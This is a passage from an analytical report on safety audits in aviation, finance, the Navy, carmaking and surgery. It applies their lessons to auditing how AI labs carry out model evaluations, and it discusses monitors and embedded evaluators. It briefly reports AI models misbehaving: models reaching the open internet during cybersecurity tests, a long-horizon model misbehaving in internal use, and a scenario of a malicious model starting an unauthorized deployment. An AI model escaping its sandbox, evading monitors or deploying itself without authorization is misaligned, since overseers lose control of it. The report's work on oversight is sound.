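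The NTSB's figure of deliberate deviations on 49% of flights appears to come from observations of this kind. Crews apparently deviate often even in front of an observer when they don't expect punishment. But they know someone is watching, so the true rate may be higher. Flight recorder data avoid that problem but can't show why a crew skipped a step, which an observer may be able to do.

There is much more evidence that these audits find drift than that they correct it or prevent accidents. Major accidents are so rare that a single airline could hardly tell whether the observers had made a difference, and the airlines that invite observers may already be more careful than others.

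An observer could similarly spend the last few days before a launch with an AI evaluation team, and might notice things that no log records, such as nobody having time to read the transcripts. This would work only if the staff believed the promise that they wouldn't be punished, and a lab that had recently disciplined someone for a missed step would have trouble convincing them.

### What gets fixed

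An audit can find real faults and still leave serious dangers unaddressed. In *Audit masquerade*, safety researcher Ben Hutchinson examined 327 corrective actions that companies took in response to safety audits. The actions mostly concerned paperwork, and he found only a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. Discussing the work on the podcast The Safety of Work, he said some audits were "very poorly calibrated" to explore daily work and its risks. Bateman, who edits a safety magazine in New Zealand, summed up the finding by saying that the audits were more a source of comfort than a way to identify serious problems.

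A count of corrective actions can't show what would have happened without the audits. Correcting paperwork sometimes matters too, since fixing a wrong valve pressure in a maintenance manual may prevent an explosion. Some of the workplaces may also have had few physical hazards left to fix. Still, an auditor who spends the day with documents will mostly find faults in documents, and the company can correct all of them without changing how anyone works.

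Such an audit fails without anyone noticing, because a report full of completed actions looks like progress. People may discover the mistake only after an accident, when hindsight distorts their judgement. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) analyzes what investigators mean when they blame an accident on poor auditing. The investigators are comparing the actual audit with an imagined one that would have found the problem. An audit like that is easy to imagine once the cause is known, so accident reports probably exaggerate how much an ordinary auditor could have seen. The paper also notes that few researchers have studied how well safety audits perform, even though organizations rely on them heavily.

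*Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011) criticizes audits of health and safety management systems. It describes organizations that produce paperwork for the audit and pursue a good score instead of a safe workplace, and it argues that auditing has become a ritual. It also lists causes that an organization could address, including confusing criteria, auditors who lack skill or independence, and workers who have no part in the audit.

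One practical response is to sort corrective actions by whether they change the written policy or what staff do. Anthropic's remedies for its four lapses included both kinds. If an AI lab only amended its policy, its next evaluation could go much the same way as the last.

### Auditors with deadlines of their own

Financial auditors work under conditions similar to those of an AI evaluation team. They have to collect enough evidence to support an opinion before the company's deadline for publishing its accounts, and the client would like a favorable result.

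Auditors sometimes save time through premature sign-off, which means marking a step as complete without having done it. Accounting researchers have studied this for decades, mostly through anonymous surveys of auditors, and commonly link it to tight time budgets. Surveys can establish that the practice exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is because auditors may forget their shortcuts or prefer not to admit them. The audit files don't help much either, since a false signature on a checklist looks the same as a real one.

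Better numbers exist for a related problem, audit opinions issued with too little evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, inspects a selection of their work every year and records a "Part I.A deficiency" when an auditor lacked sufficient and appropriate evidence for its opinion. The company's accounts may still have been correct.

The table gives the combined rates for the Big Four, the four largest firms. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025), and the last one comes from Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

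| Year of inspection | Share of inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Between 2020 and 2022 the deficiency rate more than doubled, and the rate for all inspected firms rose from 29% to 40%. The sharpest change was at Ernst & Young (EY), where inspectors found deficiencies in 12 of 56 inspected audits in 2021 and 25 of 54 in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections*. These firms specialize in checking other people's work, and they knew that the regulator would inspect some of their own.

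This looks like drift among auditors, but the rates can't establish it, because inspectors may have become stricter over the same period. Inspectors choose most audits for review because the audits seem risky, so the figures don't describe a typical audit. The rates also don't show whether deadlines caused the deficiencies. An auditor may collect too little evidence because time ran out or because nobody on the team understood the client's business.

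The Big Four's PCAOB inspection results improved in 2025. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), random variation would produce an improvement that large only about once in 14,000 times. Something else must have changed, whether in the audits, the inspection methods or the regulator's attitude.

EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. The firm told CFO Dive that it had been "very focused on improvements" because it considered the old rate unacceptable, and it links the improvement to new technology and processes. But Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the good results also came with a mostly new board at the regulator and a reconstructed inspection program. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the chairman intends to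 revise the program further.

In 2025, inspectors still recorded deficiencies in about a third of the audits they inspected at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. They also found fault with 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, October 2026) reported that the regulator's staff saw continued improvement across a broad range of firms. This is compatible with both better auditing and gentler inspection, since either would lower the rates at many firms at once.

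The PCAOB has an interest in showing that audits improved. When it announced the lower deficiency rates for 2024, it attributed them to its "focused efforts" to drive improvement. Back-checks like those in Gujarat would be a more convincing test. A second team of inspectors, unaware of the first team's results, could apply the 2023 criteria to a random sample of the 2025 audits. If they found many more deficiencies than the first team, that would mean the inspections had become more lenient.

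AI labs could have the same problem. If an outside auditor reported 20 departures from protocol one year and 8 the next, the lab would probably claim that its staff had become more careful. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know whether the auditor had looked equally hard in both years.

### The Navy's two kinds of audit

In April 1963 the US Navy submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing everyone aboard. The Navy immediately limited how deep its other submarines could go. A court of inquiry produced 166 findings of fact, 55 opinions and 19 recommendations, which contributed to the Navy's new safety requirements, according to SpaceRef. The resulting program, SUBSAFE, is still running. NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, says the Navy had no real guide to submarine safety before the accident. The Navy spent about a decade on research before issuing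 a full manual of requirements in 1974.

Slides from the U.S. Navy describe two kinds of SUBSAFE audit. A certification audit examines one submarine, which must pass before it can go on sea trials and then operate without restrictions. A functional audit examines the policies, procedures and everyday practices of a facility such as a shipyard. A certification audit might not reveal that a shipyard's usual work was getting worse if the shipyard had prepared the audited submarine very carefully.

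According to another set of U.S. Navy slides, functional audits happen every two years, and a facility must get a satisfactory result to stay on the list of authorized facilities. Before either kind of audit, the facility audits itself and corrects what it finds. It also grades its own compliance once a year. The drawback of this preparation is that the visiting auditors see a facility that has just fixed the faults it knew about. But the facility can compare its own findings with theirs, and if they find ten faults that the internal auditors missed, the internal audit needs fixing too.

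Two other features of SUBSAFE matter for organizations with launch dates. It requires "objective quality evidence", records of facts that someone else can verify, such as a measurement or a test result. An engineer's assurance that a weld is sound doesn't count, and a survey of 16 employees presumably wouldn't either. The Navy also divides authority over certification among the manager who has to deliver the submarine on time, the engineers responsible for the technical requirements, and a separate office that checks compliance, so the manager can't certify the submarine alone.

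The program's record is excellent. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee, wrote that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the program's first 50 years. The Navy did lose the Scorpion in 1968, but that submarine had not been through certification.

How much 50 years without a loss proves about SUBSAFE depends on how many submarines the Navy would have lost without it. Suppose that accidents happen independently at a steady rate. If the Navy would have lost one submarine every 25 years on average, it had an e^−2, or about 14%, chance of losing none in 50 years anyway. If it would have lost one every ten years, the chance falls to e^−5, or about 0.7%. Luck would then be a very poor explanation, but changes in submarine designs, materials and training over those decades might still be a good one. No comparable fleet went without the program, so it is hard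 to separate the effects of those changes from SUBSAFE's.

Even if SUBSAFE has prevented sinkings, its audits may not be the reason. The program also sets design requirements, controls which materials go into a submarine and trains people continually, and any of these might have prevented a sinking. General naval discipline is a less likely explanation, since the same Navy had to reform its surface fleet after fatal collisions in 2017. Crediting SUBSAFE because of its clean record resembles NASA's argument from 112 shuttle flights, although a clean record is a much less dangerous reason to keep a safeguard than to drop one.

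NASA's *NNBE Interim Report*, dated December 20, 2002, lists the Navy's system for verifying compliance among the practices that NASA might adopt. The team behind the report, which was comparing NASA and the Navy, also planned to observe a SUBSAFE certification audit. Columbia's last launch came less than four weeks later. NASA's interest is evidence that experts think well of SUBSAFE, but those experts had no controlled comparison to rely on.

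### Which features have causal support

The table ranks the main features by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Feature | Best evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay, all together | Randomized experiment on 473 plants | Causal, for honest reports and lower pollution |
| Unannounced inspections | Natural experiment at 1,984 hospitals | Probably causal, but small and temporary |
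| Accuracy pay or back-checks alone | Timing of changes within the Gujarat experiment | Suggestive |
| Accreditation | Mostly comparisons between hospitals | Association |
| Regular inspection of auditors | Deficiency rates that rose and then fell | Association, with an unclear cause |
| Observation without penalties | Use by airlines and the deviations that observers recorded | Good for finding drift; reputation for preventing accidents |
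| Separate audits of product and facility, with divided authority | SUBSAFE's record | Reputation |

A feature near the bottom isn't necessarily worse than one near the top. A randomized trial of submarine safety programs is unlikely, so the evidence for SUBSAFE may never improve. But its division of authority is easy to copy, and it directly addresses a weakness in labs where the chief executive helps judge the safety evidence.

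The strongest evidence also concerns a somewhat different problem. The auditors in Gujarat misreported because their clients paid them to be lenient and nobody checked, and the experiment removed those incentives. It did not vary how much time the auditors had, and neither did any of the other studies. A lab that adopted the Gujarat rules would have good reason to expect more honest reports from its auditors, but none of these studies tested whether its evaluation team would also stop cutting steps in the last week before a launch.

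## How the running of AI evaluations is audited now

No outsider appears to have published a check of whether staff at a large AI lab followed an evaluation's protocol. The checks that exist in late 2026 mostly cover related matters, such as the reasoning in a risk report, a model's behaviour or the wording of a framework.

### Anthropic's internal checks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously or under their names. They can send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to update the board every quarter on these reports, including any it could not substantiate. In March 2026, Anthropic published a reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether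 something might be a violation.

The informal reporting route suits cases of drift because an engineer who isn't sure whether using an old checkpoint is acceptable can ask without accusing a colleague. But any reporting channel works only if someone notices the departure from protocol. Staff who joined after a shortcut became normal may see nothing to report, in which case the board would receive no complaints.

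Version 3.4 no longer names the Alignment Stress Testing team as the internal critic. It calls for "comprehensive internal feedback" on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. This feedback goes to the two executives who approve the Risk Report, then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, which is not a disinterested reader. Any of these readers might spot a weak argument, but they are less likely to notice that a test ran on a different checkpoint from the one the report describes, unless they worked on the test.

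The closest thing to a procedural audit is a third-party review that Anthropic promises to commission about once a year. The reviewer assesses whether the company kept its policy's "main procedural commitments" and does not focus on whether the outcomes were good. Those commitments include publishing Risk Reports on time and sharing them with the board, so a reviewer could probably confirm many of them without opening an evaluation log. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the review, and none appears to be public. Anthropic found the four lapses it disclosed in 2024 through its own review.

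Anthropic reports some departures from the safeguards it describes. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company disclosed in its August report that its bioweapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A yearly reviewer who checked only the current settings could have missed this, because an 11-month gap can fall between two visits, but one who read the logs for the whole year would have had a good chance of finding it.

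### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's framework, company leaders can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. Employees can report suspected violations through the company's policy for raising concerns. This arrangement resembles Anthropic's, but OpenAI has not published a list of its own lapses as Anthropic has.

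In the governance framework it wrote for regulators, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If the reasoning assumed, for example, that a monitor covered all internal use, an auditor could later check whether it did. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

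Under Google DeepMind's framework, serious cases go to internal safety councils, but Google has said little publicly about who checks that evaluators followed the protocol. Google took part in a 2026 METR study of how labs use unreleased models, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For part of the study, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining how a malicious Claude might start an unauthorized deployment, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. A lab could test its evaluation procedures similarly by asking a trusted employee to try to get a shortened test approved.

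### What outside reviewers have found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR agreed with the company's assessment of the risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 was "generally clearly represented", but that more analysis would have helped in places.

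Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) was harsher in the next review, replying in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It thought the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, which would be 6% of the sample if this was the survey of 16 employees.

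METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the launch, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) anticipated those changes but still called the support inadequate.

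These reviews show that an outsider with confidential access can find mistakes and publish them. But METR was judging whether Anthropic's argument was sound, so its only finding about how staff had carried out a step was the miscounted answer. The reviews of Opus 4.6 also came one and three months after the model's release, too late to affect the release.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job would include checking "adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive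 this access.

The public still sees only part of what such a team learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence behind them, which is better than publishing nothing, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

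Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees. In its May review, however, METR told readers that Anthropic's case was inadequate, which is some evidence of its independence. The point about withdrawal is harder to answer. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, and nothing obliged it to.

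OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access. The pilot that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

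Transluce's pilot with OpenAI comes closest to an audit of evaluations. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, reviewing how well its internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety documentation. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which of its access requests OpenAI refused. But OpenAI must approve the staff, can request redactions, and does not allow Transluce to publish results about models that only OpenAI employees use. The safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete report.

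None of Transluce, METR, Goodfire and Apollo has the stated task of comparing an evaluation with its written protocol. Transluce's job is to judge whether OpenAI's tests are good, though it may notice that staff skipped a step. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study how models work internally. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

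### What the laws test

A law can require a lab to publish its framework, set rules for what the framework contains, or require the lab to follow it. The main laws combine these requirements differently.

| Law | Disclosure | Content of the framework | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework, and a report with each new model | Must cover listed topics, but the developer sets the thresholds | Required, with fines but no routine audit |
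| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework, and serious incidents to the state | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Framework | Much as in California | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Fuller documents for the regulator, summaries for the public | The company assesses whether its framework is adequate | The company assesses whether it followed the framework |

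SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about how well they follow their frameworks, and it protects employees who report violations. An evaluator who reports that the team skipped a promised test may have legal protection. This matters because California has no auditor to check for skipped tests, and the state's attorney general can act on a suspected violation only after learning of it.

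Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. How much auditors learn about drift will depend largely on whether they examine the run logs or mainly read policies and minutes. If they rely on the documents, their audits could lead mostly to corrected paperwork, as Hutchinson found with workplace safety audits.

The EU code makes the most useful distinction, between whether a company's framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. Companies that sign the code must regularly assess both, and must record any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. The weakness is that each company assesses itself, although the regulator receives the result.

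The laws also share some of the frameworks' problems, because the labs' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and Europe, as Williams and Freund note. When a framework uses a phrase like "as appropriate", compliance is just as hard to check after a law requires the company to follow the framework.

### Proposals for independent audits

Several groups have proposed more demanding checks. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), for example, Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside party assess whether a company is following its own safety framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage the company's reputation. They describe versions from minimal to comprehensive, so a lab could start small.

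AVERI, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance. They range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous verification of the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Detecting drift probably doesn't require the highest level, since staff who depart from a protocol out of habit aren't hiding it.

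Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results. An auditor can check a specific claim such as "we tested the released model 500 times on each task", but not a vague one such as "we tested the model thoroughly". Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, so testing only the finished version can't reveal them.

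### A procedural audit of one evaluation

Suppose a lab tests whether a model can break into computer networks. The protocol requires 25 attempts at each of 40 tasks, or 1,000 runs, on the final checkpoint.

The lab first freezes the protocol, before testing starts. The protocol should state the tasks, the checkpoint, the number of attempts, the tools, the threshold, the allowed reasons for excluding a run, and who approves changes. If the document is too sensitive to share early, the lab can send the auditor only its hash. When the auditor later reads the protocol, a matching hash proves that nobody has edited it since.

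Next, the auditor compares the weights and settings that staff tested with the ones the lab released. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights, but should watch the lab compute the hashes for both versions, because a hash sent by email is weak evidence.

The auditor then samples the run logs, after making sure that they are complete. If staff ran the whole evaluation three times and kept only the most convenient result, the surviving logs could look perfect. Records of computing jobs would show about 3,000 runs instead of 1,000. The auditor, not the lab, must choose which runs to read. If 5% of the runs departed from the protocol, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

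1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Sampling transcripts is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). If each had left a trace in only one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. To find such problems, an auditor needs software to search every log and a person to check what it flags.

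The fourth step is to rerun part of the evaluation. Suppose the lab reported that the model succeeded in 30% of 1,000 runs, and it succeeds in 42 of the auditor's 100 new runs on the same mix of tasks. If the runs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 1% of the time. The gap may be due to a tool that was broken during the original test, or to better prompts from the auditor. An auditor can't easily repeat a trial with human participants, but can have experts regrade some of the participants' work without knowing which participants had the model's help.

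The auditor then checks the departures from the protocol against the approval records, whose timestamps should come from a system that staff can't edit. The auditor should also note whether the person who signed them was responsible for the launch date, and look for approvals broad enough to cover almost anything, such as permission to "adjust the tests as needed".

Auditors do interviews last because by then they know what to ask. People can explain why a step was hard and mention things the logs didn't record. A good question is what they would have done with another week. Managers shouldn't be in the room, and the lab should promise not to punish anyone for their answers.

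The table lists the access each step needs and the closest arrangement that a lab or evaluator has publicly described.

| Step | Access needed | Closest current arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the protocol | A dated copy or its hash | None described |
| Match the checkpoint | Hashes from the testing and release systems, and the released settings | None described |
| Sample the logs | An index of all runs, computing records and the chosen transcripts | Transluce and METR at OpenAI, for selected runs |
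| Rerun a subset | The tested checkpoint, the evaluation software and computing power | METR and Apollo at OpenAI, within an agreed scope |
| Reconcile deviations | Approval records with reliable timestamps | None described |
| Interview staff | Private conversations with the people who ran the tests | Apollo at OpenAI, with limits on publication |

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. An auditor working under these terms would want to finish checking the logs before interviewing staff, to have separate evidence for anything they reveal.

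Nobody appears to have the access needed to compare hashes and read approval records, which are among the least demanding steps of an audit. They need little computing power and reveal little about how a lab trains its models, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse. Most of the work can also wait until after the launch if the lab keeps the checkpoint and the logs. An audit at that point can't stop the release, but it needn't take time from the people running the tests.

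### Passing an easy standard

The main objection to procedural audits is that a lab can pass by writing an easy protocol. The audits may even encourage this, because each demanding step in a protocol is another one that staff might miss.

Suppose one lab's protocol requires 500 attempts at a dangerous task and the lab makes only 400, while another lab's protocol requires 20 and it makes all 20. If their models succeed in 1% of attempts, the first lab has a 98% chance of seeing at least one success and the second has an 18% chance. An auditor who checked only whether each lab followed its protocol would fault the first lab and pass the second, although the first ran a far better test.

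The usual suggestion is to audit adherence and adequacy separately. An adherence auditor needs logs and approval records to check whether staff followed the protocol. An adequacy auditor needs expertise in a field such as virology or hacking to judge whether the prescribed test could have revealed the danger. In its May review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the case for it, which shows that an outsider can keep similar questions separate. Stelling and colleagues scored the content of frameworks without needing to know whether anyone followed them.

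I find this reply mostly convincing, but adequacy is harder to audit. Two competent auditors should agree on whether staff made 400 attempts but may well disagree on whether 400 was enough, and a lab that chooses its own auditor could look for a lenient one. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would help, though none of the arrangements at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to include these measures.

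Auditors should report a separate finding for steps that are too vague to test. If a protocol has 40 steps and 15 are as vague as "test as appropriate", an auditor who confirms the other 25 should report that staff followed 25 steps and that 15 couldn't be tested, rather than reporting 100% adherence. A lab will be tempted to advertise only the more flattering of the findings on adherence and adequacy, so the contract should require it to publish both together, with the number of untestable steps.

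## How procedures have been redesigned to hold under deadlines

Finding out in an audit that staff skipped a step doesn't make the step any easier to fit into the week before the next launch. To keep people doing it, an organization has to change the procedure, the schedule or who can overrule whom. The US Navy, the carmaker Daihatsu, Boeing and many hospitals have tried this, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic changed parts of their release processes.

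### Expired certificates in the Pacific

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship off Japan, and in August the USS John S. McCain hit another near Singapore. Seventeen sailors died in the two collisions.

Navy cruiser and destroyer crews must hold certifications in skills such as seamanship. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in its testimony *Navy Readiness* (2017) that 37% of the certifications for crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. The figure had been 7% two years earlier, according to Federal News Network. Eight of the 11 ships had let their seamanship certification lapse, Defense Daily reported.

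Demand for ships in the region was high, and the Japan-based ships had no dedicated training periods in their schedules. Crews had to train in whatever time their missions left, and some sailors across the fleet worked more than 100 hours a week. GAO had pointed out the missing training periods in 2015. Professional Mariner reports that the head of the Navy, Admiral Richardson, later said the auditors' findings indicated a pattern of waived training requirements throughout the 7th Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific.

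The expired certifications may not have caused the collisions. The Fitzgerald had let 15 of its 22 certifications lapse, but the McCain had let only 7 lapse (32%), slightly below the average for ships based in Japan. Gant News reports that the McCain's two longest lapses were in cruise missiles and surface fire support, which have little to do with avoiding a merchant ship. The lapses are better evidence of an overcommitted fleet than of a particular crew about to have an accident.

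The Navy dismissed the 7th Fleet's commander and ordered a one-day fleet-wide pause, according to CNN (2017). One day is too short to fix a schedule, but the Navy also created a separate command to oversee the 7th Fleet's training, presumably so that the officers who needed ships at sea would no longer decide alone whether crews were ready. It also tripled the ship-driving training planned for surface warfare officers in their first three years and added skill checks throughout their careers.

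Nobody knew whether the extra training worked. GAO's later *Navy Readiness* report found that the Navy had not put key processes in place to evaluate the changes. Senior officials said it could take 16 years or more to learn whether commanding officers had become better at driving ships. The Navy could get a partial answer much sooner by comparing skill-check scores from before and after the extra training. An AI lab that changes its evaluation procedures should be able to tell from its logs within a few releases whether staff have stopped skipping steps.

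### Crash tests that had to pass first time

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reports that an independent committee then found 174 more irregularities in 25 categories of tests, affecting 64 models and three engines. Some involved falsified results. Fortune (2023) reported that the oldest irregularity dated from 1989 and that irregularities became more common from 2014.

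The committee blamed "tight and rigid development schedules". According to Daily Sabah, its chair, Makoto Kaiami, said employees were under intense pressure to pass crash tests the first time, because every extra test destroyed a car and cost money. The committee also found that managers pushed for fast development and that frontline staff "could not ask for help when they needed it", Top Gear Philippines reports.

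A schedule that assumes every test will pass is usually unrealistic. If a car has to pass ten independent tests and has a 90% chance of passing each one first time, the chance that it passes all ten is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

Somebody will therefore have to report a failure on about two cars in three, and the schedule leaves no time for it. Falsifying a result is a deliberate violation, not drift, but a schedule like this makes both more likely.

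Daihatsu stopped shipping all the models it was producing, and Japan's transport ministry ordered the company to correct its procedures. Toyota promised to help Daihatsu review its certification work and make fundamental changes to its culture and management. The following February, Daihatsu submitted a plan in which it pledged to reform its management, its culture and the way it makes products, according to MarkLines' *Daihatsu’s actions on procedural irregularities in certification processes*.

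Toyota later found irregularities in its own certification process. Motor1 reports that under Toyota's remedy, the technology chief makes the decisions during vehicle development, but the technology chief and the quality chief share responsibility for keeping the process on track. This at least gives formal responsibility to an executive whose main job isn't finishing the car.

Pledges are not evidence that anything changed. More recorded failures would be a good sign, since a company that has stopped falsifying tests should fail some of them. An AI lab that has never had to repeat an evaluation should check whether its schedule left time for one.

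### A limit on Boeing's production

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff. Everyone survived. Investigators found that factory workers had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and that nobody had put back the bolts that held it in place. Boeing's procedures required workers to record the removal, but nobody did, so nothing prompted an inspector to check the bolts.

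Boeing had been trying to build 737s faster. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, capped monthly production of the 737 MAX and said it would not raise the cap until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control. It sent more inspectors to the factories and tracked measures such as how much work crews were finishing out of sequence. It did not approve a higher rate until October 2025.

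The production cap gave Boeing's managers a commercial reason to care about unfinished work, because it could delay the company's permission to increase production. Without a cap, a manager may gain some output by letting a plane move down the line with work unfinished. The regulator also controlled the pace directly instead of asking Boeing to be more careful at the old pace.

It is hard to say how much safer the cap made the planes. The extra inspections came at the same time, and a strike kept production well below the limit for part of 2024. Accidents of this kind are also too rare to provide a useful comparison.

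### Ticked boxes in the operating room

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a single page. The team pauses to confirm basic facts, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation, before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. In a 2009 trial in hospitals in rich and poor countries, deaths and complications fell substantially after staff began using the checklist. The trial compared each hospital only with its own past results, so other improvements, or staff knowing they were being studied, may explain part of the drop.

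Ontario then adopted surgical checklists across the province. A 2014 study compared operations before and after hospitals introduced the checklists and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications, although the hospitals reported almost perfect compliance.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. The 2009 trial may have exaggerated the benefit, or Ontario's hospitals may already have been doing most of what was on the checklist. The trial's hospitals also had help introducing the checklist and adapting it to their work, while Ontario required no team training. Finally, people may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Researchers who watch operations often find that teams have skipped items recorded as complete.

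When teams tick a checklist's boxes without using it, its benefit can be hidden. Suppose a checklist prevents a fifth of complications when a team really uses it, but only a quarter of teams do, though all of them tick every box. Complications would then fall by only 5%, which even a large study could miss. Because the records would show full compliance, the checklist would look useless, even though most teams had not tried it.

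If an evaluation protocol only requires staff to tick a box marked "transcripts reviewed", they can tick it without reading any. A better version would ask the reviewer to list which transcripts they read and write one sentence about the strangest thing in each. That takes longer but is much harder to fake.

### Reviews between stages at OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI changed its process after some employees began using a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. Staff then turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When they replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably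 more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access.

The replay was a fairly easy test because staff had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. More encouragingly, OpenAI also found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it behaved more safely in real use.

OpenAI has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt employees less, and says this has not weakened them. The change may well be sensible, because people look for ways around a monitor that keeps raising false alarms. But each such adjustment will seem small and reasonable, as Rasmussen would have predicted, so a lab should record every one and occasionally compare the current settings with the originals.

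In November 2026 OpenAI described a three-stage process: research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release. For Astra, OpenAI had already introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before staff can use it in their ordinary work.

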